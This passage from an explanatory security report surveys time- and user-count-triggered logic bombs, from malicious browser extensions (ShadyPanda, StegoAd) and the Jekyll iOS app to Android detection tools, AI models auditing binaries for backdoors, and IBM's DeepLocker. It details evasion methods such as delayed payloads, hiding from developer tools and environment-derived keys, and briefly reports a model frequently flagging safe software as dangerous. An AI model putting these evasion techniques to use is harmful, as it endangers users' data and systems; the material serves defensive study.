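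The criminal investigations deal more directly with Newag's conduct. Poland's Internal Security Agency referred the matter to prosecutors in Nowy Sącz, Newag's home town, in October 2022, more than a year before the public heard of it. The prosecutors initially played it down. After the findings became public, regional prosecutors in Kraków took over and began investigating suspected fraud and interference with important computer data. By December 2024, Redford and colleagues had counted six official investigations, two of them criminal.

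In a separate investigation, Poland's anti-corruption bureau (CBA) has been auditing a 2016 contract under which Newag supplied 17 trains to the region of West Pomerania. The audit began in March 2024, according to CBA's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*. The country's competition authority has also opened a preliminary inquiry into Newag's market practices, and Spider's Web reported no outcome in March 2026. There appears to be no public record of a judgment in the lawsuits or of criminal charges against Newag.

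## Browser extensions that turned harmful after gaining users

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or translating text. Many extensions can read every page their users open. Browsers install new versions automatically, so a publisher can change what an extension does on all its users' computers at once. Clean Master, an extension that clears a browser's stored files, worked normally for years until an update in mid-2024 made it spy on its users. Inspecting Clean Master before the update would have revealed nothing, because its publisher had not yet added the harmful code. The locks in the Polish trains, by contrast, were already in the software, so anyone who could copy it could look for them.

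### What a user-count trigger needs

An attacker has good reason to wait until a program is popular, because the program can then do more harm or earn more money, and because people take a large number of users as a sign of safety. But a copy on one computer cannot count the copies on others, so it has to get the number of users from an outside source.

An extension could check how many users it has by downloading its own app store page, which usually shows the number, and release its payload once that number passes a threshold. An inspector would find both the request and the threshold in the code, and they would look suspicious because few honest extensions need to know how popular they are. A tester could trigger the payload by supplying a fake page with a very high number.

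Each copy of the extension can also report to a server that the attacker controls, which counts the users. If the server sends back the total and the extension compares it with the threshold, the threshold is again in the extension's code. If the server sends only "start" or "wait", an inspector can find the code that responds to the message but can't tell whether "start" will be sent at 100,000 users, on a certain date or when somebody decides to send it. A tester can trigger the payload by faking the "start" message, but only if the payload is already in the extension and doesn't arrive with the message.

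The attacker can also check the number of users manually and publish a harmful update when it is high enough. Earlier versions then contain neither a trigger condition nor a payload, so strictly speaking they are not dormant. Setting the clock forward would expose the NuGet packages, which have fixed trigger dates, but it reveals nothing in these earlier versions. The evidence is in the changes between the two versions and in any records the publisher keeps.

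### ShadyPanda

In December 2025, *4.3 Million Browsers Infected*, by the security company Koi, attributed Clean Master and many other extensions to one group, which Koi named ShadyPanda. News reports tend to conflate its figures. For example, Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* links 145 extensions to a campaign that began in 2018 and reached 4.3 million browsers. In Koi's account, the 145 extensions were part of a fraud in 2023, and the 4.3 million users were those of two other sets of five extensions each.

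The 145 extensions, 20 for Chrome and 125 for Microsoft's Edge, offered wallpapers or productivity tools. When a user clicked through to eBay, Amazon or Booking.com, the extensions added a tracking code that earned ShadyPanda a commission on any purchase. Koi does not give a total number of users for these extensions.

Clean Master was one of five extensions that together had about 300,000 users. It alone had more than 200,000 installations, and Google had labelled it "Featured" and "Verified". The publisher uploaded three of the five in 2018 and 2019. In mid-2024, all five received the same malicious code through an ordinary automatic update. From then on, each affected browser contacted a server every hour, downloaded whatever JavaScript code the server offered, and ran it with full access to the browser's extension functions.

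After the update, the trigger condition was a reply from the server, and the operators could replace the payload every hour. When Koi examined it, the payload recorded every address a user visited, the time of the visit, and the page that had led there. It also gave each user a lasting identifier, which the browser's synchronisation copied to their other devices. Koi warns that the operators could switch to stealing passwords or planting ransomware without another update.

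Browsers use rules called a Content Security Policy to restrict the code an extension may run. The update got around these rules with its own interpreter, a 158-kilobyte program that reads JavaScript as text and carries out the instructions. The browser treated only the interpreter as running code. The malware also behaved harmlessly whenever someone opened the browser's developer tools, which researchers use to inspect what an extension does.

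Koi reports no counter or threshold in the code, and the operators chose when to release the update. They had secretly tracked installations beforehand, so they probably knew how many users they had, but the 300,000 they had reached by then may not have been a target.

It is also unclear how long the operators had planned to misuse the extensions. Koi presents the long wait as a strategy that ShadyPanda adopted after stores kept removing its cruder extensions in 2023 and early 2024. But three of the five extensions had been in the stores since 2018 or 2019. The clean versions would look the same whether the operators intended to misuse them from the start or decided in 2024 to make money from harmless extensions they already had.

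The other group accounts for most of the 4.3 million. Starlab Technology, which published Clean Master on Edge, launched five more Edge extensions around 2023, and they gained over 4 million installations. WeTab, which replaces the new tab page, had 3 million of these. According to Koi, it sent browsing histories, search queries and the exact positions of mouse clicks to servers in China. Koi accuses all five extensions of such spying in its opening summary, but calls only two of them comprehensive spyware in its detailed account. Koi mentions no harmless period for WeTab, so WeTab is not evidence of a delayed trigger.

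WeTab's publisher disputes the findings. Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* quotes a translated statement in which the publisher says its own checks found no backdoor for running remote code and none of the malicious behaviour Koi described. Koi had found that backdoor in the Clean Master group and warned only that an update could add it to WeTab. In the quoted passage, the publisher does not say what data WeTab collects or where it sends it.

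Google had removed Clean Master and the related Chrome extensions by the time Koi published its findings, but all five Starlab extensions were still available on Edge. Microsoft then told news outlets that it had removed the malicious ones, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025). WeTab stayed in Google's store, where Koi's *DarkSpectre* listed two copies at the end of December, with more than 300,000 installations combined. Removing an extension from a store doesn't necessarily delete it from browsers that already have it, and Koi warned that the hourly downloads could continue on infected machines.

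In its December follow-up, Koi raised the estimate for ShadyPanda to 5.6 million users after finding over 100 more extensions. Nine of these were actively malicious. Koi calls more than 85 others "dormant sleepers", although it describes their code as clean. It suspects them largely because of shared infrastructure. Koi started with two web domains that provided ordinary features, such as weather displays, to known ShadyPanda extensions, and followed the connections. This method is reasonable for deciding which extensions to watch, but it can cast suspicion on an honest developer who uses the same service. In February 2026, Koi withdrew one domain from the follow-up's list of malicious addresses because it had no evidence of a connection.

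### An app that passed review and then changed

ShadyPanda had to update Clean Master to make it harmful, which gave the stores another chance to inspect it. An attacker may be able to make software harmful without an update. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) described an iPhone app that passed Apple's review and later changed its behaviour when a server sent a signal, although its code stayed the same.

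Apple signs each app it approves, and iPhones run only code with its signature. The Jekyll app complied with this rule. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology made it by deliberately adding programming errors to an existing news reader. These errors let a message from their server change the order in which the app ran its own approved instructions.

A greeting-card app illustrates the idea. One part reads the user's address book to send cards to friends, and another reports failed deliveries to the server. Both have a legitimate purpose, and nothing in the reviewed program sends the address book to the server. The attacker's message makes the app jump from the first part to the second, so it sends the address book as if it were an error report. A reviewer who had tested every path through the app would have missed the theft, because the path between those two parts did not exist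 until the message arrived.

Apple approved the news reader after seven days. The researchers installed it on their own devices, immediately withdrew it from the store, and confirmed from Apple's download figures that nobody else had it. They also set the server to send the signal only to particular network addresses. On iOS 6, the newest version at the time, the altered app could record video, post tweets and dial numbers without the user's consent. On iOS 5 it could also send emails and text messages. The researchers told Apple about the attack in March 2013.

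A single approval can't show how often Apple's reviewers would have missed such an app. Wang and colleagues also admit that they left some of the hidden pieces as unused code, which a reviewer could have noticed and removed. They argue that an attacker could assemble the same attack from parts of the app's working features. Reviewers would then have to find the planted errors at submission, and no method can find every programming error in every program.

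### Extensions that outwait the reviewers

A campaign disclosed in June 2026 used a much shorter wait. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) describes 119 malicious extensions with about 2.6 million users. They imitated popular ad blockers, translators and video downloaders, and worked as advertised. The payload stayed inactive for 3 to 5.5 days after installation, and in some variants it then ran only one time in ten. If someone opened the developer tools, the wait continued indefinitely.

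Koi had already described one of these extensions, New Tab - Customized Dashboard, which waited three days and then activated on about 10% of page loads. By the formula for repeated tests, a reviewer who loads 29 pages after the three days has a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. The reviewer could set the clock forward instead of waiting, but this may not work if the server keeps its own record of the installation date.

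Many of the extensions got their payload from a server that checked each request before answering. Among other things, it looked for information about how long ago the user had installed the extension. A researcher who contacted the server directly received an empty reply. The operators also used Google Analytics, a service that counts website visitors, to follow their users' activity almost in real time. They therefore had a running total of users and a server that could withhold the payload until that total was high enough, which is what a user-count trigger requires. Microsoft does not report that they used the total this way.

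### What the defences can catch, and what they cost

Koi blames the stores for inspecting extensions only at submission. It sells a monitoring service, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Microsoft says that automated tools and human reviewers check every extension before publication and that it continues to scan extensions afterwards, but the latest phase of StegoAd still ran for 25 months.

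Careful review of every update might have stopped Clean Master. Koi says static analysis would not have caught it. That is true of the clean versions, but the 2024 update contained an hourly download routine and a JavaScript interpreter, and an extension for clearing stored files has no obvious use for either. The main drawback of such reviews is the labour required. Chrome's store holds nearly 200,000 active extensions. If each had one update a month and a reviewer spent ten minutes on it, reviews would take about 33,000 hours a month, the work of roughly 200 full-time staff. Slow reviews would also delay security fixes, by a week each if every review took as long as Apple's approval of the Jekyll app.

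Comparing each version with the last one reduces a reviewer's work because they can concentrate on what changed. But developers usually run their code through a tool that shortens names, and the tool may produce different names each time. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) compared Chrome extensions with their Edge counterparts. Their first method found measurable similarity in only 196 of 586 pairs of versions, largely because of such differences. They then compared the structure of the programs with the names removed. Version comparison also can't expose a payload that stays on a server, or a Jekyll app whose code never changes.

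The same study suggests an easier measure, that stores act on each other's removals. It found 11 malicious extensions on Edge, with almost 134,000 users, that had stayed there for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome counterparts as malware. In December 2025, the researchers reported seven that were still malicious and available, and Microsoft removed five within a day. Windows Report's *Microsoft Banned This Extension But Google Kept Promoting It* describes the reverse case, an image-saving tool that Google removed more than a year after Microsoft did. However, 72% of the extensions missing from Chrome's store have no published reason for their removal. Some developers withdraw their own extensions, so another store can't treat every disappearance as a warning.

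Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, bans remotely loaded code. An extension must carry all its code in its own package, so an attacker has to put the payload where a reviewer can see it. The ban is hard to enforce because an interpreter can treat downloaded text as instructions, and StegoAd's operators continued their campaign after moving to the new format. Downloaded data can also control a malicious extension, and Koi found four that followed instructions in a downloaded settings file. Stores can't simply ban such data, because legitimate extensions need it too. An ad blocker, for example, has to download a fresh list of advertisements to block. The ban on remote code also slows down honest developers, who can't correct faulty code from their own server and have to wait for the store to approve a new version.

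A company can also delay updates and let other people run them first. This helps only if somebody discovers the harm before the delay ends. With a two-week delay, the company would have received Clean Master's harmful update two weeks late and then kept it for about 17 months, until Koi's report. The delay also applies to security fixes. If an extension has four security fixes a year, a two-week delay leaves its users exposed for 56 days a year to flaws that the publisher has already repaired, and attackers can study each repair to find the flaw. The company could let security fixes through at once, but a malicious publisher can call any update a security fix, so somebody at the company would still have to review these updates to check the claim.

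Network monitoring can catch behaviour that was missing from the code at review. A browser that contacts the same server every hour, even when nobody is using it, produces a regular pattern that a company can look for. The contents of the traffic are less helpful, because ShadyPanda's extensions encrypted browsing histories before sending them and many of StegoAd's payloads arrived inside image files. The histories went to a server whose name resembled Clean Master's, and StegoAd's reports to Google Analytics would have been hard to pick out because many legitimate websites send data there too. Monitoring usually reveals a payload only once it has started, and it lets an employer see which sites its employees visit. It also needs staff to investigate false alarms, and most people at home have nobody to do the monitoring for them.

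The StegoAd delays suggest that a company testing an extension before allowing it should use it for ordinary browsing for at least a week, with the developer tools closed and a separate device recording the traffic. This test would probably have exposed many of StegoAd's extensions, but Clean Master would have passed it at any time before mid-2024, so the company would have to repeat the test after every update.

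## Searching Android apps for hidden conditions

A tester who runs an app sees its hidden behavior only if the trigger condition is met. A program that analyzes the app's code can look for the condition without meeting it, even if the trigger is a date years away. Much of this research concerns Android, whose app stores receive far more apps than people can check by reading the code. The tools do find logic bombs, but most of their alarms are false because ordinary apps contain many similar conditions.

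Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope* (2016), give the example of a navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a certain date and a longer one afterwards. The app legitimately needs the soldier's position and a network connection, so a scanner that looks for suspicious permissions or data transfers will find nothing wrong. Running the app before the date won't reveal the problem either. The only odd thing in the code is the comparison with a date, so their tool, also called TriggerScope, focuses on the condition more than on the behaviour that follows.

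### How TriggerScope reads a condition

Holy Colbert, a real malicious app, gets the current date from the phone's clock, turns it into text and compares it with "05212011" (21 May 2011). If the two match, the app sends spam text messages to everyone in the phone's contact list.

A programmer could see this in the source code. But stores receive apps in compiled form, where the branch is an instruction that only tests whether a number is zero and looks the same as many harmless branches. To recover the condition, TriggerScope uses *symbolic execution*, which means working through a program with labels in place of actual values. When the app reads the clock, the tool labels the result "now", and the label stays attached when the app converts the date to text. At the branch, the tool can then reconstruct the full condition, that today's date equals 21 May 2011.

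The tool next works out which parts of the app depend on the condition. For each block of code, it collects the conditions on every route from the start of the function to that block. It joins conditions on the same route with "and" and alternative routes with "or", then simplifies the result. Suppose the app reaches a date check only if q is true, and p means that the date has passed. The app takes one branch if p is true and another if it is false, and then the branches rejoin. For the code after that point, the formula is

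(p and q) or (not p and q) = q

The simplification removes the date, which is correct because this code runs whether or not the date has passed. Without this step, the tool would treat everything after a date check as part of a possible payload.

TriggerScope treats a condition as suspicious if it compares the current time with a constant, tests whether the phone is within fixed coordinates, or looks for fixed text in the body or sender of a text message. It then checks whether the condition guards a sensitive action, such as sending a message, opening a network connection or changing a file. If the guarded code only sets a variable, the tool looks for later conditions that read the variable and checks what they guard. Finally, it discards some clearly harmless comparisons, such as testing whether a stored time is zero, which only shows whether the app has saved a time yet.

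The prototype covers no other kinds of trigger. It also can't fully analyse code that an app downloads after installation, or detect a condition kept on a server.

### TriggerScope's original test

Fratantonio and colleagues tested the tool on 9,582 free apps from Google Play that used the clock, the phone's location or text messages. They assumed these apps were harmless. The tool finished about 9,300 of them within the one-hour limit, taking less than four minutes on average. Among 4,950 apps that used the clock, 1,026 had code that depended on the time, 302 had a suspicious condition, and 30 had a suspicious condition that guarded a sensitive action. The final filter left 10. Including the location and text-message apps, the tool flagged 35 in total, a false-positive rate of 0.38%.

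Two of the 35 were arguably not false alarms. RemoteLock let people unlock their phone by texting it a keyword they chose, but it also accepted a long string fixed in the code. The researchers texted this string to their own locked phone, and it unlocked. MyRemotePhone sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it "MPS: gps".

The researchers tested detection on 14 malicious apps. A contractor had written 11 of them for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the other three were real malware, including Holy Colbert. TriggerScope found a trigger in all 14. Kirin, a tool that checks the permissions that apps request, missed eight. FlowDroid, which traces private data as it leaves an app, flagged 69% of the harmless apps, although its developers did not design it to detect malware.

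Fourteen apps are too few to establish a detection rate. A tool that misses 19% of such apps would still detect all 14 about one time in twenty. All 14 also used the kinds of trigger that TriggerScope covers, so the test did not measure how well it detects other kinds.

### Why harmless apps contain the same pattern

TriggerScope is not public, so Samhi and Bartel built an open version, TSOpen, from the published description (*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, 2021). Some of the harmless apps TSOpen flagged look very much like malicious ones.

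LittlePhoto, a malicious app, waits for a text message containing a fixed string of symbols, which lets the sender install other apps on the phone. MyCarTracks, a harmless tracking app, waits for a message that starts with "GETPOS". The main difference is whether the phone's owner knows about the command and wants it, which an analyst can't tell from the code.

Date checks have the same problem. TrackMe compares the date with a constant to see whether a free trial has expired. Other apps count down to an event or check for updates after a certain day. Checks for a fixed location are less common in harmless apps, but Fratantonio and colleagues found an app that displays "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the user arrives at that station in Japan.

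Some developers plant hidden conditions to protect their work. *Resilient Decentralized Android Application Repackaging Detection Using Logic Bombs* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2018) uses them to detect altered and republished copies of an app. A scanner that worked perfectly would report these conditions too, and a person would have to find out what they were for.

### Half a million apps

Samhi and Bartel ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps chosen at random from AndroZoo, a large research collection. It finished analyzing 405,810 of them within an hour each and flagged 99,651 of those, about a quarter. Time conditions made up 98% of what it found.

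There were too many apps to check by hand, so the researchers counted a flagged app as a false alarm if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal had also flagged it. This gave about 69,800 false alarms, or 17.2% of the apps analysed. The rate among harmless apps alone would be higher, because the total also includes malicious ones. But antivirus engines can miss a logic bomb, so a few of the alarms may have been correct.

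To find out why the rate was so far above TriggerScope's, Samhi and Bartel wanted to repeat the original test, but its authors had lost their list of harmless apps. Samhi and Bartel therefore assembled 11,338 new apps by the same criteria, and TSOpen finished analyzing 7,297 of them. The table compares the number of apps left after each step. Its TriggerScope total counts some apps more than once because those apps used more than one kind of input.

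| Step | TriggerScope | TSOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Apps analysed | 9,518 | 7,297 |
| Apps with a suspicious condition | 462 | 4,824 |
| Apps where it guards a sensitive action | 117 | 3,636 |
| Apps left after the final filter | 35 | 3,099 |

TSOpen flagged 42% of the apps it finished analyzing. Samhi and Bartel give 27% because they divide by all 11,338 apps. Ignoring well-known code libraries reduced the number of flagged apps to 1,701, or 23% of those it finished.

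Much of the difference arises before either tool analyses the code that the condition guards. TriggerScope found a suspicious condition in 5% of the apps it analysed, and TSOpen found one in 66% of its own. One reason may be that TSOpen flags ordinary time limits, such as one in a library for scanning bank cards that keeps trying to open the camera until time runs out. TriggerScope numbers each reading of the clock, which helps it distinguish elapsed time from a fixed date. TSOpen may also contain mistakes, as Samhi and Bartel acknowledge, although TriggerScope's developers saw no significant problem with its design.

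Samhi and Bartel then changed one setting at a time to see what would bring the rate on the smaller set down to about 0.3%. Their list of sensitive actions contained 12,755 functions, including ordinary ones that show text on the screen or check whether the phone is online. They had to remove more than 11,500 functions at random, over 90% of the list, to reach the target.

TSOpen failed to flag 45.7% of a set of malicious apps with the full list and between 70% and 95% with the shortened list. These figures probably overstate how many logic bombs it missed, because a malicious app doesn't necessarily contain one.

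Removing only the 68 functions that caused the most alarms also reached the target. But these include reading the phone's unique identifier, which spyware often does. A third method ignored all code outside the app's own package, the part that carries the app's name. This left 31 flagged apps, or 0.3%, but in some apps it excluded more than 93% of the code, and an attacker could put the payload in the excluded code.

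TSOpen was more useful to people who were already examining a particular app. Samhi and Bartel inspected 200 apps by hand and needed less than two minutes on average to locate malicious code using TSOpen's output. They also published TrigDB, a collection of 34 malicious apps with logic bombs and 34 harmless apps with similar conditions. Researchers can use TrigDB to study false alarms but not to learn what TSOpen misses, because Samhi and Bartel found its malicious apps by following up TSOpen's alarms.

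### What a 0.3% false-positive rate means for a store

Even a rate of 0.3% produces many false alarms when nearly all apps are harmless. If a store scans 500,000 harmless apps, the number of false alarms is

500,000 × 0.003 = 1,500

Checking 1,500 false alarms at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. TSOpen's 17% false-alarm rate would produce 85,000 false alarms, which would take more than 14,000 hours to check.

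The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common logic bombs are. Let b be the share of apps that contain one, d the share of those that the tool detects, and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that one app in 10,000 contains a logic bomb. If a tool detects every logic bomb and has a false-positive rate of 0.3%, about 3% of its alarms are correct. If it must miss 70% of the logic bombs to reach that false-positive rate, about 1% are correct.

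TriggerScope's false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower across a whole store, because its test included only apps that used the clock, location or text messages. Fratantonio and colleagues give a rate of 0.16% for the full collection from which they chose those apps. At that rate, 500,000 harmless apps would still produce 800 false alarms. A store could check 800 apps once, but it would also have to scan every update.

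### Looking for unusual conditions

A tool that uses anomaly detection learns what ordinary conditions look like and reports the exceptions, so its designers don't have to define suspicious ones in advance. *Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists 1,285 functions that give an app information about the phone or its surroundings. The paper's tool, also called Difuzer, traces this information through the app to find the conditions that use it. It can find triggers that TriggerScope doesn't cover, such as the phone's model or whether the screen is on.

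Difuzer describes each condition with nine measurements. For instance, it counts the sensitive functions that the condition guards and checks whether the guarded code starts a background task. Another measurement compares the sensitive functions in the two branches, A and B:

1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

If one branch reads the location, opens a connection and sends a text, while the other only opens a connection, the result is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A high value means the app behaves very differently depending on the condition, as an app with a logic bomb would. The researchers trained the detector on 10,000 conditions from apps that no VirusTotal engine had flagged, and it reports conditions that are too far from those in the training set.

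The researchers then ran Difuzer on 10,000 apps that antivirus engines had identified as malicious. It flagged 259 for conditions in the developers' own code. The researchers checked 102 of these by hand and judged 101 to contain a suspicious hidden operation, which gives the 99% precision in the paper's summary. But only 30 contained a logic bomb. One of these was a phone-cleaning app that compared the phone's identifier with a list of known test machines. If it found no match, it collected the phone's number, location and other details.

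Difuzer also flagged 354 apps, or 3.54%, in a test on apps presumed harmless. With library code included, it had flagged 3.39% of the malicious apps, so an alarm is almost no evidence that an app is malicious. Samhi and colleagues designed it to show an analyst where to look, and in the malicious apps it reduced the average number of conditions to examine from 14.6 per app to 0.24.

A condition that is normal in one app can be very odd in another. A navigation app needs the user's location, for example, but a calculator doesn't. In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues describe Difuzer++, the successor to Difuzer, which therefore compares each app with similar ones. This raised the share of suspicious operations that proved to be logic bombs from 29.7% to 58.8%. Difuzer++ found, for instance, a bubble-shooting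 game that identified the nearest mobile-phone mast, which can reveal roughly where a player is.

### A test with planted logic bombs

To measure how many logic bombs a tool misses, researchers need apps where they already know where the logic bombs are. In *TriggerZoo*, Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2022) created a set of such apps by automatically inserting conditions into apps from Google Play. The set has 240 apps with a condition that guards malicious behaviour and 166 with one that guards harmless behaviour. The triggers are of ten types, including dates, places, text messages and whether music is playing.

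Difuzer flagged 134 (58.3%) of the 230 malicious examples it could analyse and 41 (26.3%) of the 156 harmless ones. TSOpen flagged 14.9% of the malicious examples and 10.1% of the harmless ones. TSOpen's detection rate is low partly because the examples use ten types of trigger and TSOpen covers only three of them.

Difuzer's precision of 76.6% and TSOpen's of 68.1% would not hold in an app store, because most of the apps in TriggerZoo are malicious. If one app in 10,000 contains a logic bomb, and Difuzer detects 58.3% of such apps and flags 3.54% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in 600 is correct. Some of TriggerZoo's labels are also debatable. For example, closing the app is labelled malicious, although a harmless app might close when its trial expires.

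### Making the condition come true

Static analysis can give a tester a condition to try, as it did with RemoteLock. Without a known condition, the tester has to vary the phone's surroundings and see whether the app behaves differently.

Moving the clock forward is the simplest method. Fratantonio and colleagues describe an earlier system that ran Windows programs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and made time seem to pass at different speeds. It found time-related behaviour in four computer worms by measuring how the programs' activity changed. But a tester has to change the clock at the right moment. Samhi and Bartel give the example of a payload that starts 14 days after installation. If the tester moves the clock before installing the app, the trigger date moves too, and the payload does not run.

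Faking a location works well if the tester has a place in mind, but searching a whole country is much harder. Covering Poland would take about 14 million rectangles the size of the one that locked trains in Bydgoszcz. Testing one per second would take more than five months and would still miss that lock, which took effect only after ten days.

Some malicious apps behave harmlessly when they detect a test machine. They may look for a generic model name or a missing Bluetooth adapter, both common in simulated phones. Cerberus, a malicious program that targets bank customers, waits until the motion sensor indicates that somebody is carrying the phone, so a tester needs a real phone or realistic sensor data.

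A tester can also force the app down a branch that it would normally skip, by altering a copy so that the condition always counts as true. The tester then doesn't need to know the date or place. But this can put the app into a state that could never occur in normal use. If the tester forces the branch that handles an incoming message when no message has arrived, the app may crash before it reaches the payload. Some tools force only branches that lead to malicious code, but they have to identify that code first. Forcing also fails if the payload is encrypted and only the right input can produce the key, as in DeepLocker, a video-call program that unlocks its payload only when a particular person's face appears on camera.

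A tester can avoid impossible states by using a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. If a payload requires a date after 8 August 2027 and a message starting with a certain word, the solver supplies a suitable date and message, and the tester runs the unaltered app with both. Samhi and Bartel report that MineSweeper, a tool from 2008, used this method to find hidden behaviour in four real programs in less than 30 minutes each. A solver generally can't find the input if the app stores only a hash of it, a value that is easy to compute from the input but impractical to reverse.

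The number of paths is a more general obstacle. Each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of paths, so n conditions give 2ⁿ. Forty conditions give about a trillion paths, which would take 35 years to explore at 1,000 paths a second. According to Samhi and colleagues, an app can contain hundreds or thousands of conditions. Many of these aren't independent, which reduces the number of paths, but loops increase it. In practice, a tool has to leave some paths unexplored, and the trigger may be on one of them.

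Static tools that use symbolic execution have the same difficulty. Samhi and Bartel found that TSOpen's running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of branches and data objects in an app, while file size made little difference. TSOpen failed to finish about 20% of the apps in the large run. A store that sent every unfinished app to a human reviewer would have had more than 100,000 apps to check, in addition to the alarms.

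### Language models as code auditors

Language models can already help find hidden payloads, as Socket's AI-based scanner did with Sharp7Extend. For Android apps, *LAMD* (2025) uses language models to detect malware and explain the verdict, while *MalLoc* (2025) uses them to locate the malicious code. One difficulty is that an app may contain more code than a model can process at once, much of it supporting code unrelated to the malicious behaviour.

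BinaryAudit tests whether AI agents, language models that can operate other software, can find backdoors hidden in compiled programs without seeing the source code. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They developed it with Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers who examined the Polish trains. The agents could use Ghidra, the program that Kowalczyk's team had used on the trains. Harbor's *binary-audit*, a list of the tasks, includes some that involve time bombs in a web server called Caddy. The test also includes clean programs to measure false alarms.

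Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result in February 2026, detecting 49% of the backdoors, but it also "frequently flagged safe software as dangerous", according to Quesma, the company that ran the test. Quesma's later ranking of 26 models, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, puts Opus 4.6 second and Claude Opus 4.5 seventh, at 37%. The team had not disguised the planted code, and one member called the tasks entry-level, so a careful attacker's backdoors would probably have been harder to find.

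The 49% detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate, since a model that called every program dangerous would detect 100% of backdoors. Suppose a model with 49% detection wrongly flagged one clean program in ten. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct. The same model could be much more useful to an investigator checking two suspect programs than to a store checking half a million.

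*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026) tested how well AI agents work out what compiled programs do, and found that they still struggle with this, although they are good at finding security problems in source code. A company that wants a model to audit a supplier's program should therefore ask for the source code and compile it to check that the result matches the program, as an expert could do with Newag's archived code.

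## DeepLocker, a video-call program waiting for one face

Static analysis can find a hidden condition only if somebody can work it out from the program. In August 2018, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, IBM researchers Marc Stoecklin, Dhilung Kirat and Jiyong Jang presented a video-call program that contained neither its trigger condition nor its payload in readable form. They called the technique DeepLocker. The program was a laboratory demonstration, meant to show defenders what attackers might soon try.

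The carrier application handled video calls as usual, but it also contained an encrypted copy of WannaCry, ransomware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. IBM (2018) explains that the program secretly passed camera snapshots to a face-recognition model. For everyone except the chosen victim, nothing else happened. When the victim appeared on camera, the program got the key from the model's output, decrypted WannaCry and ran it.

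According to the talk summary, IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), antivirus engines and sandboxes did not detect the ransomware. The summary doesn't name the products. Network monitoring would not have helped before the attack either. In eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, Stoecklin says the program contained everything it needed, so unlike the StegoAd extensions, it had no reason to contact an attacker's server.

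### Keys that the program doesn't contain

In an ordinary logic bomb, an inspector can read both the condition and the payload. The code of the dishonest cash machine, for example, contains the number 9999. The programmer could instead store a hash of 9999 and have the machine hash each PIN and compare it with the stored hash. The inspector would then see only the hash, which is impractical to reverse, but could still read what the machine does when the two match. To hide those instructions as well, the programmer could encrypt them with a key calculated from the right PIN. The program wouldn't need to contain the key, because the machine could calculate it when someone entered that PIN.

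The method's strength depends on how many inputs an inspector has to try. It would not protect a four-digit PIN for long, since a computer can try all 10,000 in a moment.

The idea is much older than DeepLocker. In the early 1990s, a virus called Cheeba searched for a particular file but stored only a hash of the file's name. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) described general ways for a program to derive a key from its surroundings. In one example, an inventor wants to search a patent database without revealing her idea to its owner. Her search program contains a hash made from "smoke detector with snooze alarm" and an encrypted instruction to report back. It hashes every sequence of five words in the database and can decrypt the instruction only if it finds a match, so the owner learns the idea only if the database already contains it. Riordan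 and Schneier also foresaw a "directed virus", whose instructions decrypt only inside one company's network, where the name of a certain machine provides the key.

Ten years later, *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) showed that a tool could make this change to existing malware automatically. In tests on seven malicious Linux programs with 92 triggers between them, the tool concealed the code behind 87, of which 59 depended on text and 28 on whole numbers. If the numbers are 32 bits long, they have about 4.3 billion possible values, and an analyst whose computer tests a million a second could try them all in about 72 minutes for each trigger.

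The tool works only with a condition that one exact value satisfies, so it can't hide a test such as "on or after 8 August 2027". Even an exact date is easy to find by trial, because a century has only about 36,500 days. To hide a date properly, Riordan and Schneier needed an outside server that releases a new secret as time passes.

Hashing a photograph of the victim's face wouldn't reliably produce the key, because two photographs of the same person are never identical and the smallest change to an input gives a completely different hash. DeepLocker therefore uses a face-recognition model, which can give nearly the same output for different photographs of one person. The program turns that output into the key, so it doesn't have to store the victim's name, a photograph or the key itself.

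DeepLocker's model recognises faces correctly, including the victim's, so a test of its accuracy would find nothing wrong. The harm comes from what the program does with a correct answer. This differs from a backdoored model, which gives a wrong answer when it sees its trigger, as when the face login in *DeepPayload* (2021) accepts a stranger who holds up a handwritten sign. IBM blurs this difference by writing that DeepLocker's model behaves normally "unless it is presented with a specific input", which makes it sound like a backdoored model.

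### How hard it is to find the face

IBM calls the trigger condition "almost impossible to reverse engineer". It says an analyst who has only the model would struggle to learn what kind of target it recognises (a face, a voice, a place), which one, and what the payload does. But an analyst would normally have the whole program and could see that it sends camera frames to the model. That strongly suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the target is a face.

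*The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2020) supports IBM's claim with two arguments. One is that the key is 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. This argument is sound as long as the model can produce that many different keys. If it sorted faces into only 1,000 groups and the key depended on the group, an analyst would have 1,000 keys to try, however long each one was.

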